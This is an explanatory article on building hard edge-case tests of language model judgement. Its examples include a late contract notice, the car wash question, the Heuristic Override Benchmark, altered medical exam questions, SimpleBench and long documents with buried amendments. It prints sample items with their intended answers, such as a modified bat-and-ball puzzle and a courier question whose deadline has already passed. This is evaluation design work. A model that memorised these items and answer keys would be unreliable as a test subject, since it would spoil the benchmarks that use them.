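# Testing the judgement of language models with hard edge cases: conflicting authorities, buried facts and misleading obvious answers

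## What these tests measure and how a question is put together

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Hard edge-case testing gives the model a case in which the obvious answer is wrong, although the model has everything it needs to find the right one. The deciding fact may be stated in the question, buried in a file, or left unstated because everybody knows it. Such cases come up in ordinary advice. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document.

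In one invented case, a supply contract lets the buyer cancel with 60 days' notice before 31 December. The buyer gives notice on 20 October, 72 days ahead, which appears to be in time. But the two companies had signed an amendment that raised the notice period to 90 days. This moved the deadline from 1 November to 2 October, so the notice is 18 days late.

To answer this question, a reader has to count days and know that a signed amendment replaces the clause it amends, but doesn't need a law degree.

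### Judgement rather than knowledge

"Judgement" here means identifying which fact matters when the model already has every fact it needs. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects at the frontier of human knowledge, because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. That exam measures something different from judgement, since a model that fails a question may lack the fact it needs.

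Jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, also differ from these tests because the user is an opponent and the score counts harmful responses. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for instance, reports an attack success rate, the proportion of prompts that draw a harmful response from the model. The buyer in the contract case is asking in good faith whether the notice counts.

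A tester can check whether a model knew a fact but failed to use it by asking for the fact separately. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the biography includes the fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein, because his name and the theory appear together so often in its training text. The team also asked the models about the underlying facts separately. When the only answer options were the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model set-ups, and many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions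 correctly.

Hu and colleagues support this with a derivation in which the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly the ratio of how often each association appeared in training. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two answers learned in training. It therefore describes a model that is already ignoring the decisive fact, and does little to help predict when a model will ignore it.

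Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models on everyday requests that nobody could carry out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. When asked about the underlying common sense without the task, models could often supply it, and Wu and colleagues call the failure one of "elicitation, not competence". According to the abstract, this probing covered replies in which the model had recognised the problem but gone along with the request anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about replies that never mention the problem.

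The line between judgement and knowledge isn't sharp. Someone who had never heard of contract amendments would fail the contract case out of ignorance. The best a test writer can do is require only knowledge so common that ignorance is an unlikely reason for a wrong answer, or include that knowledge in the materials.

### The parts of an item

An item is one test question together with its materials and its answer key. The contract case breaks down like this:

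| Part | What it is | In the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Surface answer | The plausible answer that the most noticeable features suggest, and which is wrong | The notice is in time, since 72 is more than 60 |
| Decisive fact | The fact, stated or implied, that makes the surface answer wrong | The signed amendment raised the period to 90 days |
| Distractors | Material that draws attention but does not bear on the right answer | Price lists, complaints about deliveries, a quarrel over an invoice |
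| Answer key | The answer, or list of criteria, that the test treats as correct | The notice is late, because the amendment requires 90 days |

The table omits the 60-day clause, which is easy to mistake for a distractor. Distractors such as the price lists could be deleted without changing the problem, but the clause is the source of the wrong answer, so deleting it would remove that answer too. The decisive fact can be left unstated for the model to infer, in which case it is called a hidden constraint. One example is that a car must be at the car wash to be washed.

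Wu and colleagues write each item more formally, as a list of five parts, *x* = (*P*, *T*, *G*, **n**, *d*). *P* is the text the model sees. *T*, the "trap core", states why the request is impossible, and *G* is the correct explanation. **n** contains the numbers that invite a pointless calculation, and *d* labels the kind of trap. *T* corresponds to the decisive fact and *G* to the answer key. The surface answer has no symbol, presumably because in their items it is always to go ahead with the task.

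They accept an item only if *T* is impossible by common knowledge and the numbers make the request look like an ordinary planning question. The item must also have no side task that the model can complete while ignoring the trap. They call this fault a "sub-task escape", and it is easy to commit. If the contract question ended with a request for a polite covering letter to go with the notice, a model could write an excellent letter without addressing the deadline, and the grader would have nothing to mark.

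Small changes to the contract case change what it tests. If the whole story is in one paragraph, with 60 and 72 next to each other and the amendment mentioned in passing, the case tests whether a model is misled by an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. If the amendment is on page 212 of a 300-page file, the case tests whether the model can find a buried fact. To test a conflict of authorities, the case can include the contract, the amendment and an e-mail in which an account manager still promises 60 days, and the model must work out which one governs.

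### Running the test

A prompt is the text a tester sends to a model, consisting of the question and any documents that go with it. The model writes its reply one piece of text at a time instead of looking up a stored one. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the reply. This draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce "late" on one try and "in time" on the next.

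Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable options. At temperature *T* the model in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "late" a probability of 70% and "in time" 30%, it answers "late" 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 77% of the time at 0.7, and every time at zero. A single run at temperature zero therefore doesn't show whether the model barely favours the right answer or gives it a probability near 100%. Li and colleagues generally used 0.7 and ran each prompt seven or ten times, depending on the test, to estimate how often a model is right.

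Reasoning models write out their working, sometimes at great length, before they answer. Users first got this effect by prompting a model to think step by step, a technique called chain of thought. According to Wu and colleagues, developers now train for it by rewarding good results or by having a model learn from a stronger one. A model can correct its first impression as it works, but often doesn't. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, avoided the trap in only 23.8% of Wu and colleagues' 1,145 items. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the team deliberately kept items that a strong reasoning model got wrong.

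A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, so that different models are tested on the same questions. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this score rewards guessing, because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

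On a two-way question like the contract case, random guessing scores 50% on average. A model that calls every notice late out of caution gets full marks on this item, so some testers add a control version without the amendment, where "in time" is correct. Under accuracy scoring, a reply that asks whether anyone has amended the contract also earns no credit, although a careful lawyer would ask that before seeing the file.

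### Where the design came from

The idea of a surface answer comes from research on people. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, a test of three questions. In the first and best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and respondents had to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. A third of the respondents got none of the three questions right, and 17% got all of them.

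Frederick also showed how to check that a wrong answer is a lure and not just a common slip. Wrong answers clustered at the predicted value, 10 cents. In the margins, people had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, never the reverse. He also used a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People got this one right (the bagel costs 12 cents) far more often, although the algebra is identical, so weak algebra can't explain the difference. The bat-and-ball problem suggests a ready wrong answer that the banana-and-bagel problem lacks.

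In a Winograd schema, changing a word or two changes the right answer. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these schemas in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, based on an example by Terry Winograd. In that example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". "They" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain that the pairing matters because any clue other than the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun should therefore score about 50%.

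The schemas did not last as a test of common sense. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, record that the best of four entrants in the only contest, held in 2016, scored 58% on a first round of related pronoun problems. By the end of 2019, a system had scored above 90% on the schemas themselves. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build the challenge, concluded that solving schemas is not a proxy for commonsense reasoning. They also concede that nobody had a firm way to tell whether word association alone would solve a given schema.

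*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models use shortcuts to judge if one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get that right by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but this rule also gives yes for "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. McCoy and colleagues named three such rules in advance and generated 10,000 examples for each, half of them cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. Four models that did well on the standard test mostly scored below 10% on those cases, where chance is 50%. The training data did little to correct the word-overlap rule, with 2,158 examples that fitted it and 261 that went against it. The method carries over directly to judgement tests. The test writer names a suspected shortcut,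 then writes items on which it leads to the wrong answer.

A year later, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the twin idea to ten existing datasets. Experts made small edits that usually changed the right answer, for example turning two dogs in an image caption into three. They wrote the edits by hand, without using a model, so that the edits would not simply reflect one model's quirks. A model counted as consistent only if it got every version in the group right. Models scored as much as 25% lower on the edited versions than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues warn that although failing a contrast set reveals a gap in a model's abilities, passing one doesn't prove that the model has no gaps.

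Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used GPT-3 to help develop *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions whose popular answers are false, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried their drafts on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a model that imitates human text better will also imitate its errors better. The useful finding for the design of later tests was that a model can learn the misleading obvious answer directly from its training text. TruthfulQA is only partly a test of judgement, though, because it also requires factual knowledge, such as knowing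 that knuckle-cracking is harmless.

The wording of its answers also partly revealed which ones were true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested a later two-choice version with a simple statistical classifier that never saw the questions. Using six features of the answers' wording, mainly how many negations they contained, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Some of that is natural, since the true reply to a popular myth is often "no". But a contract item would have the same weakness if its two options were a curt "in time" and a long, carefully qualified "late".

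## Writing questions whose obvious answer is wrong

The writer of such a question starts with a habit: a kind of question that nearly everyone answers the same way without thinking. People who have to get a document across town in a hurry e-mail it. The writer then looks for a condition that defeats the habit. An e-mail delivers only a copy, so the habit fails when the recipient needs the paper itself. With the buyer and seller from the contract case, that gives a short item:

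> The seller needs the signed original of our notice by five o'clock. E-mail takes seconds, and their office is a ten-minute walk away. Should I e-mail it or walk over?

The item mentions a deadline and a fast way to meet it, so the obvious answer is to e-mail. The right answer is to walk, because of a constraint that isn't stated in the item.

Before going further, the writer should check that the habit is strong. One way is to replace "the signed original" with "a copy" and put the question to several models a few times each. If they don't nearly always choose e-mail, the habit is too weak to be misleading, and a correct answer to the original question doesn't show that a model overcame it.

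The condition must also rule out the habitual answer completely, using only common knowledge, and the draft's condition doesn't. Companies often sign documents electronically, and the original of an electronically signed notice is a file, which can be e-mailed. Writing "signed in ink" would fix this but draw the reader's attention to the paper original. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they drafted CORE-100, a set of paired questions. They dropped one draft because it assumed that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, and many do. Another depended on the appointment rules for passports at post offices, which most people don't know.

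Making the lure stronger can also ruin an item. In one test, Li and colleagues described a flat tyre and a nearby business that couldn't repair it, then made the business sound increasingly car-related, from "a small convenience store" to "a full-service gas station with a car ...". The last of these might well repair tyres. They drew no conclusion from that test.

The writer can leave the condition unstated, as in the e-mail item, or state it without comment. Even without comment, if a short version of the contract case has a separate sentence about an amendment to the notice period, readers will wonder why it is there. The amendment draws less attention in a sentence that also gives other information, such as "Since the March amendment, deliveries go to the Leeds warehouse and either side gives 90 days' notice." The writer should also cut words like "however" and "note that".

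Last, the writer looks for anything else that gives the answer away. A reader who sees the answer options without the case should do no better than chance. The writer also checks the set as a whole, because if the option that takes more work is always right, only control versions will expose a model that always recommends it.

### Hidden constraints and the car wash

The best-known example of a hidden constraint comes from a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

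Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a larger trial, run through Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one connection. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Two scored eight out of ten, GPT-5 scored seven, and 12 others scored between one and six. The remaining 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never got it right.

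The overall success rate hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Over ten runs each, the models gave 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%, against 21% on the first try. Repetition showed which models had been lucky and that at least one had been unlucky, since GLM-4.7 failed its first try and then got six out of ten.

The written reasons are more informative than the scores. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose to drive on its first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking. If a test recorded only the choice, Sonar would get credit for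 its first run, and the results would not show that Sonnet had nearly reached the right answer.

Hardly anyone would ask this question, which is a fair objection to it. Asking whether to walk or drive implies that both would work, so a charitable listener may suppose that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, which is good advice if the car is already there. Of the 10,000 people who answered the question for comparison, 71.5% chose to drive, so the answer isn't obvious to everyone. A writer can reduce the ambiguity by saying where the car is, though that also draws attention to the car.

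One question is also a poor basis for ranking models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. The question is also now famous, so the answer may be in a model's training data, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

### How the cue and the constraint combine

Li and colleagues used the car wash to measure how strong the habit is. They took seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and read off the probabilities of the two answers directly, without letting the models write anything. Their score is

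*s* = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ran from 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, which makes it about a million times as probable.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, so a model that treated the constraint as decisive would favour driving throughout. Instead, the preference for walking faded as the distance grew, and the six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. For comparison, the team ran the same distances with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. The two curves had much the same shape. At a distance *d* they were related roughly by

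*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ,

where δ is a negative number that differs from model to model, between −2.0 and −10.1. In other words, needing the car at the car wash counted against walking by a roughly fixed amount, which a short enough distance could outweigh.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings. But it only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its score there was 0.9, or about a 71% chance of walking, so a δ of −2.5 was enough to switch it to driving. The check on the strength of the habit should catch this case, because the model got the answer right without having much of a habit to overcome.

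These measurements capture a model's immediate leaning, but most people use models that write before they answer. GPT-OSS-120B was very reliable here, yet it got one out of ten in Wunderlich's test, where it had to give reasons and the distance was 50 metres. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the gap to the written reasoning alone, but it shows why a model's score should be quoted with the exact set-up.

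### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to find out whether the car wash example was an isolated case. Each scenario combines one of four kinds of cue with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. The cue is that something is close, quick or cheap, or that its name seems to match the need, as "gas station" seems to match a tyre problem. Fifteen of the 20 combinations produced natural everyday scenarios. The main score comes from 142 prompts in which the constraint applies, and the rest are variants and controls.

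The team tested 14 models, ten times on each prompt, and describes the commercial ones as July 2026 versions. Mean accuracy where the constraint applied was 84.2%, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Counting only the prompts that a model got right all ten times lowers the mean to 69.3%. The kind of constraint made a large difference:

| Constraint | What the model has to notice | Example | Mean accuracy |
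|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | A step is missing or the time is wrong | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The business doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability | The chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

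Presence questions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on them and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%. The car wash question is therefore one of an unusually difficult group, and a test made only of such questions would make models look worse than HOB as a whole does.

It isn't clear why presence is so hard. One guess is that people rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash, but often complain that a sofa is heavy. The type of cue may also matter. HOB's presence scenarios use only closeness and speed as cues, and closeness was the most misleading of the four cues, with 74.0% accuracy against 83.3% to 91.2% for the others. Some of the difficulty in the top row of the table may therefore come from the closeness cue.

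The team also wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue for 19 scenarios. In the car-wash family, these put the car wash 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away and two miles away. Mean accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened, and 12 of the 14 models improved at each step, which fits the distance measurements. Most people would drive two miles anyway, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the models noticed the constraint more often. As the cue weakens, the habit of choosing by distance starts to give the right answer, and the item no longer tests whether a model noticed the constraint.

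Li and colleagues wrote another set of variants, ranging from implicit to explicit, to test how much it helps to spell out the constraint. The explicit car-wash version states that the car is parked at home and asks how to get it to the car wash. That is a different and much easier question, so a higher score on it wouldn't show what the added information did. They report this flaw themselves. A cleaner edit would add a clause about where the car is and leave the question unchanged.

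### Familiar puzzles with a change

A writer can also take a puzzle that models have almost certainly memorised and change it so that the known solution fails. Frederick's bat-and-ball problem is a good candidate because its answer appears all over the internet. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, though many people answer ten. If the writer changes the bat's price to exactly a dollar, the ball costs ten cents and the memorised answer is wrong.

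Someone who has never heard of the puzzle would find this version trivial, so a wrong answer from a model suggests memorisation rather than weak arithmetic. But the missing words "more than the ball" look like a typing error, so a model that answers five cents may be answering the question the user seems to have meant. The writer can make the change look deliberate, for instance by saying that the price tag on the bat reads $1.00. It also helps to give the model the original puzzle first, because if it can't solve that one, a failure on the altered version has nothing to do with a memorised answer.

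*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that draw on familiar cases from medical examinations. The questions aim to trigger the *Einstellung* effect, in which familiar features of a problem prompt a habitual solution and block a better one. In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which in examination questions often points to bleeding in the brain. This patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o nevertheless argued that a bleed was possible because a recording of the patient's brain activity was abnormal, but the recording would be abnormal for any patient without a brain.

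Kim and colleagues also made the obvious answer wrong in two other ways. Fifty-three of the questions include seeking more information as an option. In those built around that option, the usual diagnosis or treatment looks plausible, but the facts don't yet justify it. In other questions, a test result is close to the usual cut-off for treatment, but that cut-off doesn't apply to the patient described. An example from outside the set is a resting pulse of 48, which is low for most adults but ordinary for an endurance athlete. To avoid testing rare knowledge, the team included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

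Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, all from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Each model's score is an average over 15 runs. Between runs, the team changed the patient's age by up to ten days, which makes no medical difference, so that the model's answers could vary. They used the agreement among a model's answers to measure its confidence. The answers agreed more than their accuracy justified, which fits a misleading obvious answer better than it fits random errors.

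It's harder to say that the *Einstellung* effect caused the errors. The set doesn't include unaltered versions of the same cases, so we can't directly measure what the changes did. The models did much better on a standard set of clinical questions, but those questions differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues concede that their expert review supports the content of the questions but doesn't establish that they measure the effect. At least one failure seems to have had another cause. Faced with an untrustworthy blood-pressure reading in a case involving an amputated limb, o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. The habit of rechecking a doubtful reading may have contributed, but the answer also depended on a mistake about what equipment exists.

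On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly, so the questions themselves may be flawed. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20 and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made its answers vary. That is reasonable for ambiguous questions, but if the answer key were mistaken, a model that always gave the right answer would be marked wrong every time. They also checked the eight by hand and found no systematic fault, which is better evidence that the questions were sound.

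The paper left newer reasoning models to future work. Its scores are for models that are two years old, so the question set is now more useful as a collection of ways to alter a familiar case.

### Requests that rest on an impossible premise

In the designs described so far, one of the obvious answers is right. A writer can also describe an impossible task, as Wu and colleagues did, so that the obvious answer, to help with it, is wrong.

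The contract case is easy to adapt. Under the original 60-day clause, the buyer's notice had to arrive by 1 November. On 5 November the buyer asks which of two couriers to use so that the notice arrives in time. One charges £12 and delivers the next morning, and the other charges £30 and delivers within three hours. The correct answer is that neither can deliver it in time, because the deadline passed four days ago. But if the model only compares prices and delivery times, the £30 courier looks like the sensible choice for someone in a hurry.

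The wording of the request determines whether the obvious answer is wrong. The £30 courier is the wrong answer here because the buyer wants the notice to arrive in time. If the buyer asked only how to send the notice, the courier could be good advice, because a late notice might still open a negotiation.

The answer format can also exclude the right answer or give it away. A forced choice between the two couriers leaves out the right answer, and adding "neither" as a third option hints that something is wrong. The writer can ask for a free reply, which is harder to grade, or also offer "neither" on ordinary questions, where it is the wrong choice. An option to seek more information, like the one in mARC-QA, also needs to be wrong on some questions, or a model could score well by choosing it whenever it appears.

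### How quickly the questions wear out

SimpleBench shows how much models have improved on questions like these. The creator of the AI Explained channel, known as Philip, designed it as a test that ordinary people would pass and models would fail. Its questions cover space and time, social situations, and trick questions, which SimpleBench calls "linguistic adversarial robustness". According to *SimpleBench*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%.

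| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Released September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Released November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | Comparison group | 83.7% |

The June score took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 79.6%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark leaders. The September figure comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a snapshot of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit. That snapshot lists GPT-6 Astra Pro just behind, at 86.5%. The SimpleBench team has since struck out the claim on its front page that people outperform every model.

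The human figure is too rough to say that models have clearly overtaken people. The nine participants each answered 25 questions, giving about 225 answers. If those answers are treated as independent, the standard error is √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 79% to 89%. Fable 5.1's score falls within that range. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only nine people took part. An early version of the site put the human score at 90% or more, which no model in the September snapshot had reached.

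The leading model's error rate fell from 58.3% to 13.4% in about two years, which is far too large a drop to be noise. The cause is less certain. Models have become better at reasoning in general, but a developer can also train a model on trick questions until it answers as if a trick is likely. The standard SimpleBench instructions may encourage this, because they tell the model to "always pick the most realistic answer". Someone asking for everyday advice gives no such hint, so a high score on SimpleBench doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the same kind of trap in an ordinary request.

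Researchers can still find easy questions that models get wrong, but they have to search harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 prompts, about a fifth of them public, chosen to be easy to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising when a leading model fails. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from problems of visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

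## Burying the decisive fact in a long file

A model may overlook the decisive fact entirely in a long file, which is less likely when the whole question fits in one paragraph. The chance of missing the fact in a long file depends largely on whether the question describes it.

The standard test of finding information in long documents is the "needle in a haystack", which Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester inserts a sentence into a long document and asks about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on novels, criticises this method because a sentence unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find. It can be easier still if the question repeats the sentence's words. If page 104 of a contract file gives the door code of the Leeds warehouse, and the question is "What is the door code of the Leeds warehouse?", the model only has to match a phrase.

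Now suppose that page 104 contains the amendment to the notice period, and the question is whether the contract will end on 31 December. The question has no phrase that the model can match to the amendment. The model has to infer that the end date depends on a notice period, and that the two companies may have changed that period since signing the contract. It may also stop early, because the 60-day clause near the front of the file seems to settle the matter. Unlike a model that can't find the door code, one that misses the amendment still has a plausible but wrong answer to give.

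### The contract case as a 200-page file

In this version of the contract case, three pages matter:

| Page | Content |
|---|---|
| 12 | Clause 14.2: either party may end the contract on 31 December by giving sixty days' notice |
| 104 | Signed amendment: in clause 14.2, "sixty" becomes "ninety" |
| 187 | The buyer's notice, dated 20 October |
| The other 197 | Price lists, invoices, delivery schedules, complaints |

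The buyer asks, "Will our supply contract end on 31 December?" The correct answer is no, because the notice came 18 days late. A grader can mark an answer this short quickly, unlike the long pieces of work in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

The writer then has to read the other 197 pages, because a letter in which the seller complains about late notice would reveal the answer, and one in which the seller agrees to overlook the delay would change it. This file has one signed amendment and nothing that contradicts it, because disputes over which document governs are a separate difficulty.

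### What the writer can vary

The pages added to lengthen a file should have no bearing on the answer, since they can otherwise make the problem harder in other ways. Three more supply contracts, for example, would give the model more to work out as well as more to read. In July 2025, Chroma, a company that makes search databases, tested 18 models on longer and longer inputs while keeping the task equally complex. Performance was uneven as the length increased. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title. If it holds for the contract case, a model could find the amendment and still do worse because of the pages around it.

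The writer can also move the amendment within the file. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, and much worse when it was in the middle. Lou and Shin (2026) note in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that this was true even of models built for long inputs.

Length and position can interact, so it helps to vary both. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) combines 15 lengths, from 10,000 to a million characters, with four positions and three background texts for each length, to make 180 versions of a question. Models have to cite the sentence that supports their answer, so the tester can see whether they found it. As the title indicates, finding that sentence was the main obstacle.

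A fact is easier to find when it shares wording with the question. NoLiMa, a test described in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), removes nearly all of this shared wording. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know that the opera house is in Dresden. The contract file avoids this problem because clause 14.2 connects the amendment to the buyer's question, even though the two share no significant words. For an easier version, the writer could reword the amendment to read "Notice to end the contract on 31 December is now ninety days."

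Near-miss passages are distractors that resemble the decisive fact. The Chroma study tested models with none, one or four of them, and accuracy fell as the number rose, according to *P6*, hamel.dev's notes on the study. In the contract file, a near miss might be a clause requiring 45 days' notice of a price rise. If a reply calculates the deadline from 45 days, the tester knows which passage misled the model.

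In 2023, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and models made more mistakes. A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a problem about picking kiwis, five of which were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. The strongest models of late 2026 probably rarely make this mistake, since the best of them got nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right.

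Finally, the writer can decide whether the model must combine passages to find the decisive fact. The amendment on page 104 makes sense only with clause 14.2, which is 92 pages away. If the amendment restated the whole clause, the model would need only page 104 and the buyer's letter.

### Failure to find and failure to use

A wrong answer about the contract doesn't show whether the model missed the amendment or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these, the tester can ask the same question with the full file and again with only the decisive pages. Here are invented results for 100 items like the contract case, with a third condition added:

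| What the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full file | 60% |
| The full file and the numbers of the decisive pages | 78% |
| Only the decisive pages | 90% |

Given only the clause, the amendment and the letter, the model still gets 10% of the items wrong because it fails to use the facts. With the full file, its accuracy drops another 30 points. Providing page numbers recovers 18 of those points, which were lost because the model failed to find the facts. The other 12 are lost even with the page numbers, presumably because the surrounding text interferes.

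The 90% is probably too high, because picking three pages out of a 200-page file signals that those pages matter and makes the amendment hard to overlook. Mixing in a dozen ordinary pages from the same file would weaken that hint. The tester should also read the replies to the full file. If a reply mentions the amendment and dismisses it, the model found the fact but failed to use it, whatever the average scores are.

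Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, made this comparison on a large scale. People wrote all 15,000 questions in the dataset, which covers 5,859 real PDF documents, and marked the pages that support nearly every answer. The team tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions. Six of them scored as follows, with half credit for partly correct answers:

| Model | Right pages only | Three pages chosen by a search tool | All pages |
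|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

The three best models scored only 2.3 to 4.8 points lower when given the whole document than when given just the relevant pages. A model that does well with the relevant pages can still do much worse with the whole document. GPT-5.5 led MUSE Glimmer by only about two points with the relevant pages, but by almost 19 with the whole document. No model scored above 21.4% without the document, so the models were not simply remembering the answers.

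The small gap at the top partly reflects the choice of questions. Of the 1,452 questions, 413 are about charts and come from one-page documents, so the models had no long file to search. If the models did equally well on these questions in both conditions, the gap on the rest would be about 3.2 to 6.7 points. The models also read documents of more than eight pages in batches and combined their findings, so the results don't show how well they handle a long file in one reading. The questions require looking up, comparing and calculating, but they don't have a misleading obvious answer that would make a model stop too soon. The contract file would probably produce a larger gap.

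Even so, the figures suggest that the strongest models handle long inputs much better than the models tested in *Lost in the Middle*. They don't show whether models still do worst when the fact is in the middle.

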